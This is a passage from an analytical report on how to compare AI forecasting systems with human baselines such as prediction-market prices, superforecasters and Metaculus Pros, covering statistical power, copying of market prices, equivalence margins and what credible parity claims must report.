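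## Market prices as the human baseline

A prediction-market price is the only human baseline that researchers can look up without recruiting anyone. It is also the hardest to describe, because nobody outside the exchange knows who the traders are, how much each has staked, or whether each is a person or a bot.

### What a price combines

If a contract pays $1, a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying below 70 cents or selling above it. How the price relates to traders' beliefs depends on how much each is willing to stake. In one standard model, traders size their bets to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, and the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by money:

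Price = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is a trader's money and pᵢ is the probability she assigns to the event. Suppose three traders with $100, $100 and $800 assign probabilities of 60%, 70% and 95%. The price will be 89 cents, although the unweighted mean of their probabilities is 75%. If the event happens, the first two traders' money shrinks to about $67 and $79 and the third's grows to about $854, so the third trader's opinion counts for more in the next market. A market therefore weights people by their track records without an organiser calculating the weights, but it also gives extra weight to people who started with more money or got lucky.

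Traders choose which markets to enter, so they tend to bet on subjects they think they know, and they can trade again whenever news arrives. But prices can differ from the probabilities traders would give. Someone who bets against a very unlikely event priced at 3 cents has to lock up 97 cents, perhaps for years, to earn 3. Few people will bother, so the price may stay too high.

Bots also trade in these markets, so an AI that matches a 2026 price may partly be matching other AIs, and an AI that never narrows its accuracy gap with the price may still be improving if the price is becoming more accurate too. Some "market" prices on ForecastBench are combined forecasts from Metaculus and RAND, which involve no trading.

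### The Good Judgment Project's markets and polls

The Good Judgment Project tested whether a market price is more accurate than a panel's combined forecast. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) describes two seasons of the experiment, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. The project randomly assigned participants to trade on a prediction market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. It ranked the traders by their earnings and the others by Brier score. Because the assignment was random, people's preference for trading could not explain any difference in accuracy between the groups.

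In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the plain mean of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result, the teams' combined forecasts beat the market. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

A market price is therefore harder to beat than a simple average of volunteers' forecasts, but a well-run group of forecasters can outperform it. The experiment can't show how today's exchanges, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, would compare, since their traders risk their own money and choose their own markets.

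### Fifteen models without search

Douven compared 15 language models with prices on Manifold, where people bet play money. The study included 254 yes-or-no questions with at least 75 traders each, and the comparison with prices covered 208 of them. The models answered from memory after thinking briefly, and could not search for news.

Comparing such a model with a market's closing price would be unfair, because traders keep learning until the question closes. Douven instead used the last price on or before the date when each model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores were still 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's. The table shows four of the models and the average forecast of all 15.

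| | Training data ends | Model's score | Market's score at that date | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | September 2024 | 0.338 | 0.204 | 1.66 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | January 2025 | 0.377 | 0.143 | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 2.06 |
| Mean of all 15 | August 2025 | 0.266 | 0.132 | 2.01 |

The ratios can't be used to rank the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score of any single model but a worse ratio than GPT-5.2, because Sonnet's training data ended later, when the market had become more accurate.

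The later dates also make the test less like forecasting. By August 2025, 156 of the 208 questions had closed, so the matched price for those was the closing price, and Claude might have learned the answers in training. The models whose training data ended in September 2024 give a cleaner comparison, since only 27 questions had closed by then. Some markets did not yet exist on the matching date, and for those Douven used the opening price, which may reflect later news. When every market whose price had not yet moved was excluded, the ratios were still between 1.40 and 2.68.

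All 15 models also did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored only about 1.2 times the market's 0.204. Most of GPT-5.2's deficit therefore came from confident mistakes. Models without search don't always do this badly. Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026) gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no other information. On questions that closed after the training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the average rate of "yes" answers for every question would have scored about 0.216, and nobody could have known that rate exactly in advance. They did not compare the models with market prices, so their result doesn't show how far behind the market the models were.

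Schoenegger and colleagues had found twelve models statistically indistinguishable from a tournament crowd, which seems to contradict Douven's result. Douven attributes the discrepancy to the different human baselines. The tournament crowd consisted of volunteers with no special stake in being accurate, while market traders bet repeatedly, react to one another and bring specialist knowledge. Matching the volunteers is therefore weak evidence that a model would match the traders.

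That is a good reason to expect a larger gap, but it isn't the whole explanation, because the models themselves did worse in Douven's study. The twelve models in the tournament had a combined score of 0.20, while Douven's fifteen scored 0.266 on different questions.

The models had no search access, which also limits how far the result applies to AI forecasters in use. Traders can read everything published up to the matching date, while a model retains only part of its training data. The systems that rank near the superforecasters on ForecastBench all do their own research or combine several models. Douven's ratios measure only what a model can recall and infer on its own.

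### Copying a price

ForecastBench has the opposite problem, because it gives its tournament models the market price from about ten days earlier. Some of GPT-4.5's forecasts match those prices exactly, which is stronger evidence of copying than their correlation of 0.994. The correlation alone does not prove copying, since two good forecasters working separately will also agree on most questions, particularly when many prices are close to 0% or 100%.

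The best evidence comes from giving the same model the same questions with and without the price. *The Copier Line* examined 2,916 such pairs from ForecastBench's own runs. Adding the price improved the Brier Index by a median of 15.7 points. The median index was 68.1 with prices and 51.5 without them, barely above the 50 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the typical model did slightly worse than the price it was given.

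Copying market prices can also hide progress. Bastani and colleagues found that the best scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year among models that received prices, and by 0.036 among models that did not. They also pointed out that copying a ten-day-old price is a poor strategy for a system with internet access, because it could look up the current price.

Several high-ranking outside entries also stay close to the market price. For one anonymous entry in the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price on the day they were due. This doesn't show whether the system copied the price, looked up a newer one, or reached the same answer by itself.

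### Checking the August 2026 analysis

The pseudonymous author Dominus posted *The Copier Line* on a forum in August 2026, with a link to the code. Its main contribution is to calculate the score a forecaster would get by only repeating the market price.

Repeating the price from the day the forecasts are due would give an adjusted score of zero. But the price supplied with the question is older and less accurate. On 3,175 questions where both were known, the supplied price scored 0.0843 and the later one 0.0767, so copying the supplied price costs about 0.0076. Adding this to the market's average error of 0.0769 across all resolved questions gives the index for a pure copier:

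(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 ≈ 70.9

Repeating the later price would give a score of 72.3. These calculations are correct, and they make the leaderboard much easier to interpret. At the time, 204 of its 273 entries scored no better than simply copying the market price. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above that level, and Cassi's best entry scored 5.7 points above it.

The analysis then tested 527 sets of forecasts, including many not on that leaderboard. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price "they were shown", but the test used the later, more accurate price. An entry that copied the supplied price could therefore count as significantly worse than the market. The 527 sets probably also include forecasts from models that ForecastBench ran without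 showing them any price.

The same choice makes it harder to beat the market. If the older price was also 0.0076 worse on the questions that the superforecasters and Cassi answered, the superforecasters beat the price they were given by about 0.025 instead of 0.017, and Cassi beat it by about 0.030 instead of 0.022. Dominus did not test those larger leads for significance, so we still don't know whether any entry reliably beats the supplied price.

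The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the market price on the due date because tournament entrants have tools. That price is a reasonable standard for a system that can look it up on the web, but a harsher one for a model that had only the earlier price.

The correction for multiple tests is sound, though its result depends on how it is applied. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

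0.05 × k / 527

Cassi's p-value was 0.004, the superforecasters' was 0.017, and the third-best entry's was 0.035. For 0.004 to pass, at least 43 entries would need p-values that low, so no entry passes.

Dominus appears to have tested for winners and losers separately. If all the results had gone into one two-sided test, the 442 clear losers would have raised the threshold to about 0.042, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would have passed. But the combined test allows about 5% of its findings to be false, which is 22 out of 444, and both winners could be among those 22. So testing for winners separately is the better way to find out whether anyone beat the market.

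Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction because other people had named them before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human baseline before anyone knew their scores, but not for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out in its July parity announcement because it had done so well on the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' p-value of 0.017 is therefore easier to accept uncorrected than Cassi's smaller one, even though it comes from only 57 questions.

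### Improving on a price without beating it

An AI forecast that is less accurate than a market price can still improve accuracy when combined with it. Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster on 1,610 actively traded questions from a popular prediction market. The system did slightly worse than the price, but combining the two did better than the price alone. Halawi and colleagues' system had also slightly improved a crowd's forecast despite being less accurate than the crowd.

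A weighted version of the identity for averaging forecasts shows when this can happen. If the AI has weight w and the price has weight 1 − w, then

Combined score = w × AI's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. A small amount of the AI's forecast helps whenever the AI's deficit is smaller than D. Suppose the AI is 0.010 worse than the price and typically differs from it by 15 percentage points, which makes D equal to 0.0225. Giving the AI a weight of 25% would improve on the price by about 0.0017. A system that copied the price would have a D of almost zero and could add almost nothing.

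The team's live test against market prices had only 64 resolved questions, too few to detect a small lead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that a test needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.02 lead over a price. By the same calculation, a test with 64 questions would reliably detect only a lead of about 0.047 or more. A forecaster who stays closer to the price would need fewer questions, because the difference in scores would vary less. With the variation in the superforecasters' results, a 64-question test could detect a lead of about 0.023, which is still larger than the lead either the superforecasters or Cassi had over the later price.

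A larger analysis found that most language models add very little information beyond the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) used 370,972 resolved forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. It measured how much better a statistical model fit the outcomes when given an AI's forecast as well as the price. After correction for small samples, the average logarithmic score improved by about 0.001, equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 0.1% more probability. The improvement did not grow between 2024 and 2026.

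The same measure was about 0.09 for the superforecasters, or roughly 9% more probability. The human figure is based on 23 people who together answered 56 market questions in a single round, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The analysis comes from a team that also builds forecasting systems.

This is consistent with the AIA result, because most of the forecasts came from general models in standard tests, where they had little chance of learning anything that traders had missed. Outside systems that did their own research scored somewhat higher, though this is only a hypothesis in the analysis because the evidence was fragile. Research may therefore matter more than model size for finding what the market has missed.

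### Federal Reserve decisions

Markets are hard to beat at predicting interest-rate decisions, because traders follow these decisions closely and policymakers signal their intentions. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on a study in which Kalshi beat professional forecasters. When a market already favours the right outcome, a rival can score better only by being more confident. If the price is 93% and the event happens, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only about 0.005.

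In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Fed decisions going back to November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper guarded against leaked answers and found that the AI matched but did not beat the market. According to the AI's explanation of its April 2026 forecast, it relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, it had also started from Polymarket and a tracker based on futures prices.

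An AI that reads the market price and stays near it will match the market without much judgment of its own. Consulting prices is still sensible research, and ForecastBench's superforecasters also did it. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers cannot avoid following traders when they overreact. That may be true of the system in this test, but a developer could build one that makes its own forecast before looking at the price.

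The superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times article reporting that they were 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment has reason to publicise favourable coverage, but the newspaper made the comparison.

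The main weakness is the small number of decisions. The Fed schedules eight meetings a year, so the AI test can have covered only about 14. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* pooled four central banks and could still compare forecasts on only 25 meetings. Successive decisions are also related, so a forecaster with the right view of the economy may be right several times in a row. The superforecasters' record is encouraging, but it covers one narrow subject, and an AI that matches the market on that subject may not match it on others.

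### Trading profits

An AI that makes money on a prediction market seems to have beaten the price in the most convincing way possible. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that he had made $2 million on Kalshi, about 57,000 times his original $35. FutureSearch told the blog that its system had beaten the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

A trader can profit without being more accurate than the market price. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and its contract costs 60 cents. A bot that forecasts 95% will buy, and it will make an average of 10 cents per contract before fees. It profits because its forecast and the true chance are both above the price. But its forecast is off by 25 percentage points and the price by 10, so its Brier score would be worse on average.

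Profits also depend on when a trader bets and how much she stakes. If news makes an event almost certain, the first bot to read it can buy at 60 cents before the price jumps to 99. It earns 39 cents through speed, with hardly any forecasting. A forecaster with accurate probabilities can still go broke by betting too much on each contract.

Success stories also come from survivors, since people who lost their money have little reason to tell a journalist about it. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings. Someone who staked everything on each of 16 even bets would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of winning them all. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, the odds would be about 1 in 3,500. Real traders make many smaller bets, but the example shows how a modest advantage and reckless staking can occasionally produce a spectacular record.

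The founder's account also suggests that the opportunity was limited. When Alexander asked whether he could repeat the feat, the founder said no, because Kalshi had only so much easy money and his AI had already taken it. In a thinly traded market, a pricing mistake may be worth only a few thousand dollars before someone corrects it. A person might not spend several hours researching that, while a bot can check hundreds of markets every week. The profits are good evidence that AI can find neglected mistakes with little effort, but much weaker evidence of its accuracy on heavily traded questions, where other people have already looked.

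Not all AIs make money on these markets, either. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%. The large difference between exchanges suggests that the results depended heavily on something other than forecasting skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov run a rival benchmark that scores probabilities instead of profits, but their objection applies to gains as well as losses. To show that an AI forecasts better than a market, its developer would need to publish every forecast it made, including those it didn't bet on, with the market price at the time.

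## What a credible claim must report

To judge a claim that AI forecasts as well as people, readers need to know who the people were, what both sides knew and how the researchers chose what to compare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report on a human baseline should contain. It draws on advice from 23 experts and is meant for AI developers who test whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but most of it applies equally well to forecasting. At a minimum, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and scores, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also explain how they recruited and motivated people, how long people actually spent on a typical question, how uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the AI's.

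Developers often leave some of this out, and research papers have gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that developers gave many details inconsistently and omitted a few. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers. Some omitted the scaffold around the model, and none of the eight papers on AI agents gave the cost of running the agents.

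### Who the people were and how hard they tried

McCaslin and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues (2025) on human baselines, complain that some developers call a model "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. In forecasting, the choice of humans can change the result. The same Claude forecasts tied with ForecastBench's public panel but lost to its superforecasters. The size of the group also matters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov repeat a description of one human baseline as a crowd of 925 forecasters, although probably only a few dozen answered a typical question. A precise claim would be "as accurate as the median of about eight superforecasters in July 2024".

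A claim should describe the questions as carefully as it describes the human forecasters. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed one of two templates. A reader told only that an AI "forecasts world events" would not guess that half the questions were about armed conflicts.

Knowing how the human forecasters were recruited, what they were paid and how long they worked helps readers tell a lack of skill from a lack of effort. McCaslin and colleagues worry that poorly motivated experts will make a model look more dangerous than it is. In forecasting, poorly motivated people likewise make the AI look more skilled than it is. The time people actually spent is more informative than the time limit, because someone paid a flat fee may spend only one hour on a task that allows three.

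Dropout can make the human baseline look better than the group that started. Suppose 100 people start a tournament with an average Brier score of 0.20, and the 40 who leave average 0.25. The remaining 60 average 0.167, so the human score improves although nobody has forecast any better. A study should therefore report how many people it invited, how many started and how many finished, along with the early scores of those who left.

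### The same questions, at the same time

The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. Backtests are faster, but even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model taking a backtest in 2025 can rule out "yes" if it has the date of the test, because nobody could have confirmed that answer by then.

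Halawi and colleagues' backtest used questions that had resolved by January 2024, including some with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve so early only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset needed no forecasting for this reason. In another team's dataset, the share was at least 10%.

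Questions written from news reports after the event can be worse, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset of such questions includes one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question suggests the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from that dataset and gave it no news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing.

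Both sides should also answer on the same date. On ForecastBench's market questions, a price about ten days newer scored 0.0076 Brier points better, several times the gap of roughly 0.001 between Cassi's system and the superforecasters overall. Even the live 2024 round did not match the dates exactly. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), members of the public could answer at any time in the seven days before the deadline, while the models received their questions 24 hours before it. The models' short window was meant to stop developers from steering the answers by hand, but it left some people answering with older news than the models had.

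Researchers should state which tools the AI system and the human forecasters had, whether either could see a market price, and whether either could see the other's forecasts. Giving both sides identical information is hard, because a program can read hundreds of articles in the time a person reads five. Researchers don't need to remove that advantage, since speed is part of what an AI system offers.

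### Matching the two sides

A claim should compare a team's combined forecast with another team's, and an individual's forecast with another individual's. Otherwise the benefit of averaging can look like a difference in skill. Once the forecasts exist, it takes almost no extra work to report four scores: those of the typical person, the combined people, the typical AI run and the combined AI runs. The number of runs matters because a model can give a different answer each time, and Alur and colleagues warn that ignoring this variation threatens the validity of published results.

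Researchers should choose the rule for combining forecasts before they see any outcomes. In Sevilla's data, changing the rule changed a crowd's Brier score by about 20%, so someone who chose the rule afterwards could often decide whether the humans or the AI won. Metaculus fixed its bot team at ten members for spring 2026 and kept to that number, even though a team of four scored best.

The AI entry needs to be chosen with the same care, because the top of a long leaderboard is partly luck. Paleka and colleagues show that a leaderboard can also favour gamblers over honest forecasters. In their example, a hidden fair coin decides whether a series of other coins will each land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. An honest forecaster doesn't know which, and says 50% for every flip. One gambler always says 67% and another always says 33%. Their expected logarithmic scores per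 flip are below, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| | Coins favour heads | Coins favour tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| Always 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 |

A single event, such as an election, can affect the answers to hundreds of questions about the following year. A forecaster who gives honest probabilities has the best average score across the possible outcomes, but if others bet heavily on each outcome, one of them will almost certainly finish first over a long series of such questions. A developer who enters several systems with different leanings will probably have one that guessed right, and adding more questions about the same year doesn't solve the problem. Researchers need to name the entry in advance, or test the winner again in a later period when different events decide the answers.

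*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that researchers publish their plan before the run, in a form outsiders can verify, and pilot the baseline first. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that developers state which results would have changed their conclusion. For a forecasting claim, this means that before the first question closes, researchers publish the entry, the rule for combining forecasts and the largest difference that will count as a tie.

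### A simple forecast for comparison

Even a fair comparison between an AI and a group of people can mislead if both did worse than an easy alternative. Where a market exists, that alternative is its price. Paleka and colleagues argue that ambitious benchmarks should openly give the AI past market data and measure its edge over the crowd. An AI that only copied the market would then show no edge. This would also address the suspicion that a model matched human forecasters by finding their forecasts online.

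Questions without a market need another reference, such as how often similar questions resolve "yes". Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions, about 29% of which resolved "yes". The usual rate on Metaculus is about 30%, and forecasting 30% for every question would have earned a Brier score of about 0.21 (lower is better). Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, which shows skill. But no people answered the questions, so the result can't show whether the model was better than a human forecaster.

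No single measure of accuracy is enough either. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, but her Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099) and her forecast is much more useful.

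The logarithmic score severely penalises a confident forecast that an organiser wrongly marks as incorrect. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and organisers get 5% of the answers wrong, Paleka and colleagues' formula implies that forecasters should never go below 9% or above 91%, whatever they believe. Bosse and colleagues estimated that their automatic system resolved about 5% of questions incorrectly. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question. A study that uses automatic answers should therefore check a sample by hand and report the error rate.

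### How many questions are enough

A probability is hard to check, because each event happens only once. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives 70% to a series of events and another gives 60%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01, and she scores worse on every event that doesn't happen. A study would need about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting her advantage.

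For the Metaculus teams, the required number follows from the spring 2026 confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. Half its width is 3.62, which is about 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is 1.82. Multiplying by the square root of the 99 questions gives the standard deviation from one question to the next:

1.82 × √99 ≈ 18 points

The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* is (2.8 × *s* / *d*)², where *s* is this standard deviation. This is the same formula used for the twelve-model study. The table uses the unrounded value of *s*, 18.15.

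| True difference between the teams | Questions needed | Seasons of 99 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 2,600 | 26 |
| 2 points | about 650 | 7 |
| 3 points | about 290 | 3 |
| 5 points | about 100 | 1 |

One season can therefore detect a 5-point lead but is almost useless for detecting a 1-point lead. At three seasons a year, collecting 2,600 questions would take almost nine years, and the bots that answered the first questions would no longer be in use by then.

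These figures assume that the questions are independent. If 99 questions came in groups of three on related subjects, with a correlation of 0.2 between the score differences within each group, they would carry as much information as

99 / (1 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 71

independent ones. The smallest lead that the season could reliably detect would rise from about 5 points to 6. Authors should report how they grouped related questions, since treating each one as separate makes an interval too narrow.

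### How close counts as equal

To claim that an AI is as good as a group of people, researchers need to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference fits inside it.

The spring interval, −4.87 to 2.37, fits just within a margin of 5 points but extends beyond a margin of 2 points at both ends. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, here about −4.3 to 1.8, and leads to the same two conclusions. The spring data therefore support "equal to within 5 points" but not "equal to within 2".

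Whether that counts as equality depends on how much 5 points matter. On events with a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who randomly says 35% or 65% trails a perfect one by about 5 points, and one who says 40% or 60% trails by about 2. On Metaculus's leaderboard, the Pros lead the ordinary users' Community Prediction by 13.6 points, so a margin of 5 would allow a gap more than a third as large. A margin of 2 seems closer to what most readers would take "as good as the Pros" to mean. Readers would have reason to distrust a margin of 5 if it was chosen after the interval was known to end at −4.87, because 5 is just wide enough to include that value.

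The average score alone can mislead. The bots' summer 2026 score of −0.26 was closer to zero than their spring score, but the summer result is weaker evidence of equality because its estimated 95% interval, from about −6.6 to 6.1, doesn't fit inside even the 5-point margin.

If the teams were exactly equal, a test would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other. If the bots were really 1 point behind, it would need about 2,000. Showing that two teams are nearly equal can take more data than showing that one is better, which is a good reason to be wary of parity claims based on a single season.

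### Whether the people may use AI

Metaculus's Pros have used AI tools in their work, and a ban would be hard to enforce on people who forecast from home over several days. An AI system's matching forecasters who had AI help is different from its matching unaided human judgment, so a study should state which tools forecasters were allowed to use and which they used.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI assistance, which found a large benefit. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people from an online research service six questions with numerical answers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. For one group, the model had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and for the other, to be overconfident and ignore how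 often similar things had happened. A control group had an older, weaker model that would not give forecasts.

The superforecasting assistant reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately biased one reduced it by 28%. The difference between the two assistants was not significant and depended heavily on one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, on which the superforecasting assistant's users did slightly worse than the control group. Without that question, the reductions were 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the biased one, but the researchers calculated these figures after seeing the data.

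A bad assistant may have helped because most people have no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, and even a poor estimate gives them somewhere to start. An experienced forecaster would look the number up, so she would probably gain less. The control group also had an AI, so the experiment measured the benefit of having a better assistant, not the benefit of having one. The 991 participants answered only six questions. Adding participants makes the result for those questions more precise, but it can't show how well the result would hold for others.

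A newer, much smaller trial had less encouraging results. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) put 78 students and other adults from Berkeley, California, into teams of three. Some teams had access to one of four AI models, and the rest had none. Each person forecast live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

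| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with the AI did better than any of the four models alone and almost as well as the market. But Ming defined the groups after watching people work, so those nine may simply have been better forecasters to begin with. Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only 0.011 better than those without it, and a difference that small could easily be chance. On average, both groups did much worse than the models alone. Ming presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger, preregistered one.

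AI assistance may also affect a crowd differently from its members. If everyone consults the same model, their errors become more similar, so averaging removes less of the error. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign of this. But *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate and the crowd less accurate. A claim that uses an AI-assisted panel must therefore report scores for both the panel's combined forecast and its individual members.

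The argument for an unaided baseline is that it measures only human judgment. If the panel consults the system under test, the AI is partly being compared with itself, and a tie may mean only that people copied its answers. An unaided panel is also easier to compare across years, because an aided one improves whenever the models do. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of a good human baseline, experts can use the internet but not AI.

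Supporters of an aided baseline reply that nobody hires forecasters to work without modern tools. Good Judgment advocates combining superforecasters with AI, and sells forecasts made by people who use AI. If an AI beats people working without their usual tools, a client still doesn't know whether to replace a team that has them.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. A claim that AI has matched human judgment requires a comparison with people working without AI, while a claim that AI can replace an organisation's forecasters requires one with people who use it. The most informative design would have an unaided panel, an AI-aided panel and the AI alone answer the same questions. The gap between the aided panel and the AI alone would show whether people still add anything. If a study can include only one panel, I would favour the aided one for commercial claims, because few clients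 have any use for a comparison with unaided people.

### Cost, renewal and interests

Elite forecasters are scarce, and using them is slow and expensive. Alexander estimates that hiring a superforecaster team for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. ForecastBench paid 39 superforecasters $1,000 each, before bonuses, for about 1,600 answers, or roughly $24 an answer. Detecting a gap of 0.010 on its market questions would take about 330 resolved questions. Researchers would have to ask about 520 if as many questions stayed open as in the 2024 round. At eight answers per question and $24 an answer, that would cost around $100,000.

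On a fixed budget, some of the requirements conflict. The money that bought eight answers to each of 200 questions could have bought three answers to each of about 530. Researchers could detect smaller differences with the larger set, but they would be comparing the AI with a weaker human crowd. Secrecy and openness also conflict. Organisers have to hide human forecasts while questions are open, or bots will copy them, but should publish them afterwards so that others can check the scores.

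Renewing the human round is expensive, but the work can be spread over the year. ForecastBench issues new questions every two weeks, so a panel that answered 20 market questions from each set would reach 520 in a year. This would cost about as much as one large round, and the baseline would never be two years old. Results would still take time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus's analysis of its spring tournament, appeared on 2 September, more than four months after the tournament ended in mid-April.

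Disclosing interests is easy, and de Neufville does it by mentioning his work with Preseen when he reports its results. Bosse and colleagues work for FutureSearch, and Metaculus offers its Pros' services to clients while running the contest between the Pros and the bots. An interest doesn't make a result wrong, but knowing about it helps readers decide which choices to check first. They can check those choices when the forecasts and code are published, which is why *The Copier Line* is useful even though its author is anonymous.

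Several other requirements also take almost no extra effort, including naming the group, fixing the rules in advance, reporting a simple reference and setting an equivalence margin. The table shows how far the main comparisons meet each requirement except disclosure, which varies by author. "Partly" means that a comparison meets the requirement only in some respects, and a dash means that the requirement doesn't apply.

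| | Twelve models and volunteers, 2024 | ForecastBench panels, 2024 | ForecastBench parity result, 2026 | Metaculus Pro and bot teams, 2026 | Metaculus Cup, 2026 | ForecastBench entries and market prices, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the human group | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Reports recruitment, pay, time and dropout | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Same unresolved questions at the same time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
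| Same information, or differences stated | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Individuals face individuals, teams face teams | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Rules and AI entries fixed in advance | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Simple reference | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Human forecasts renewed | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalence margin set in advance | No | – | No | No | – | – |
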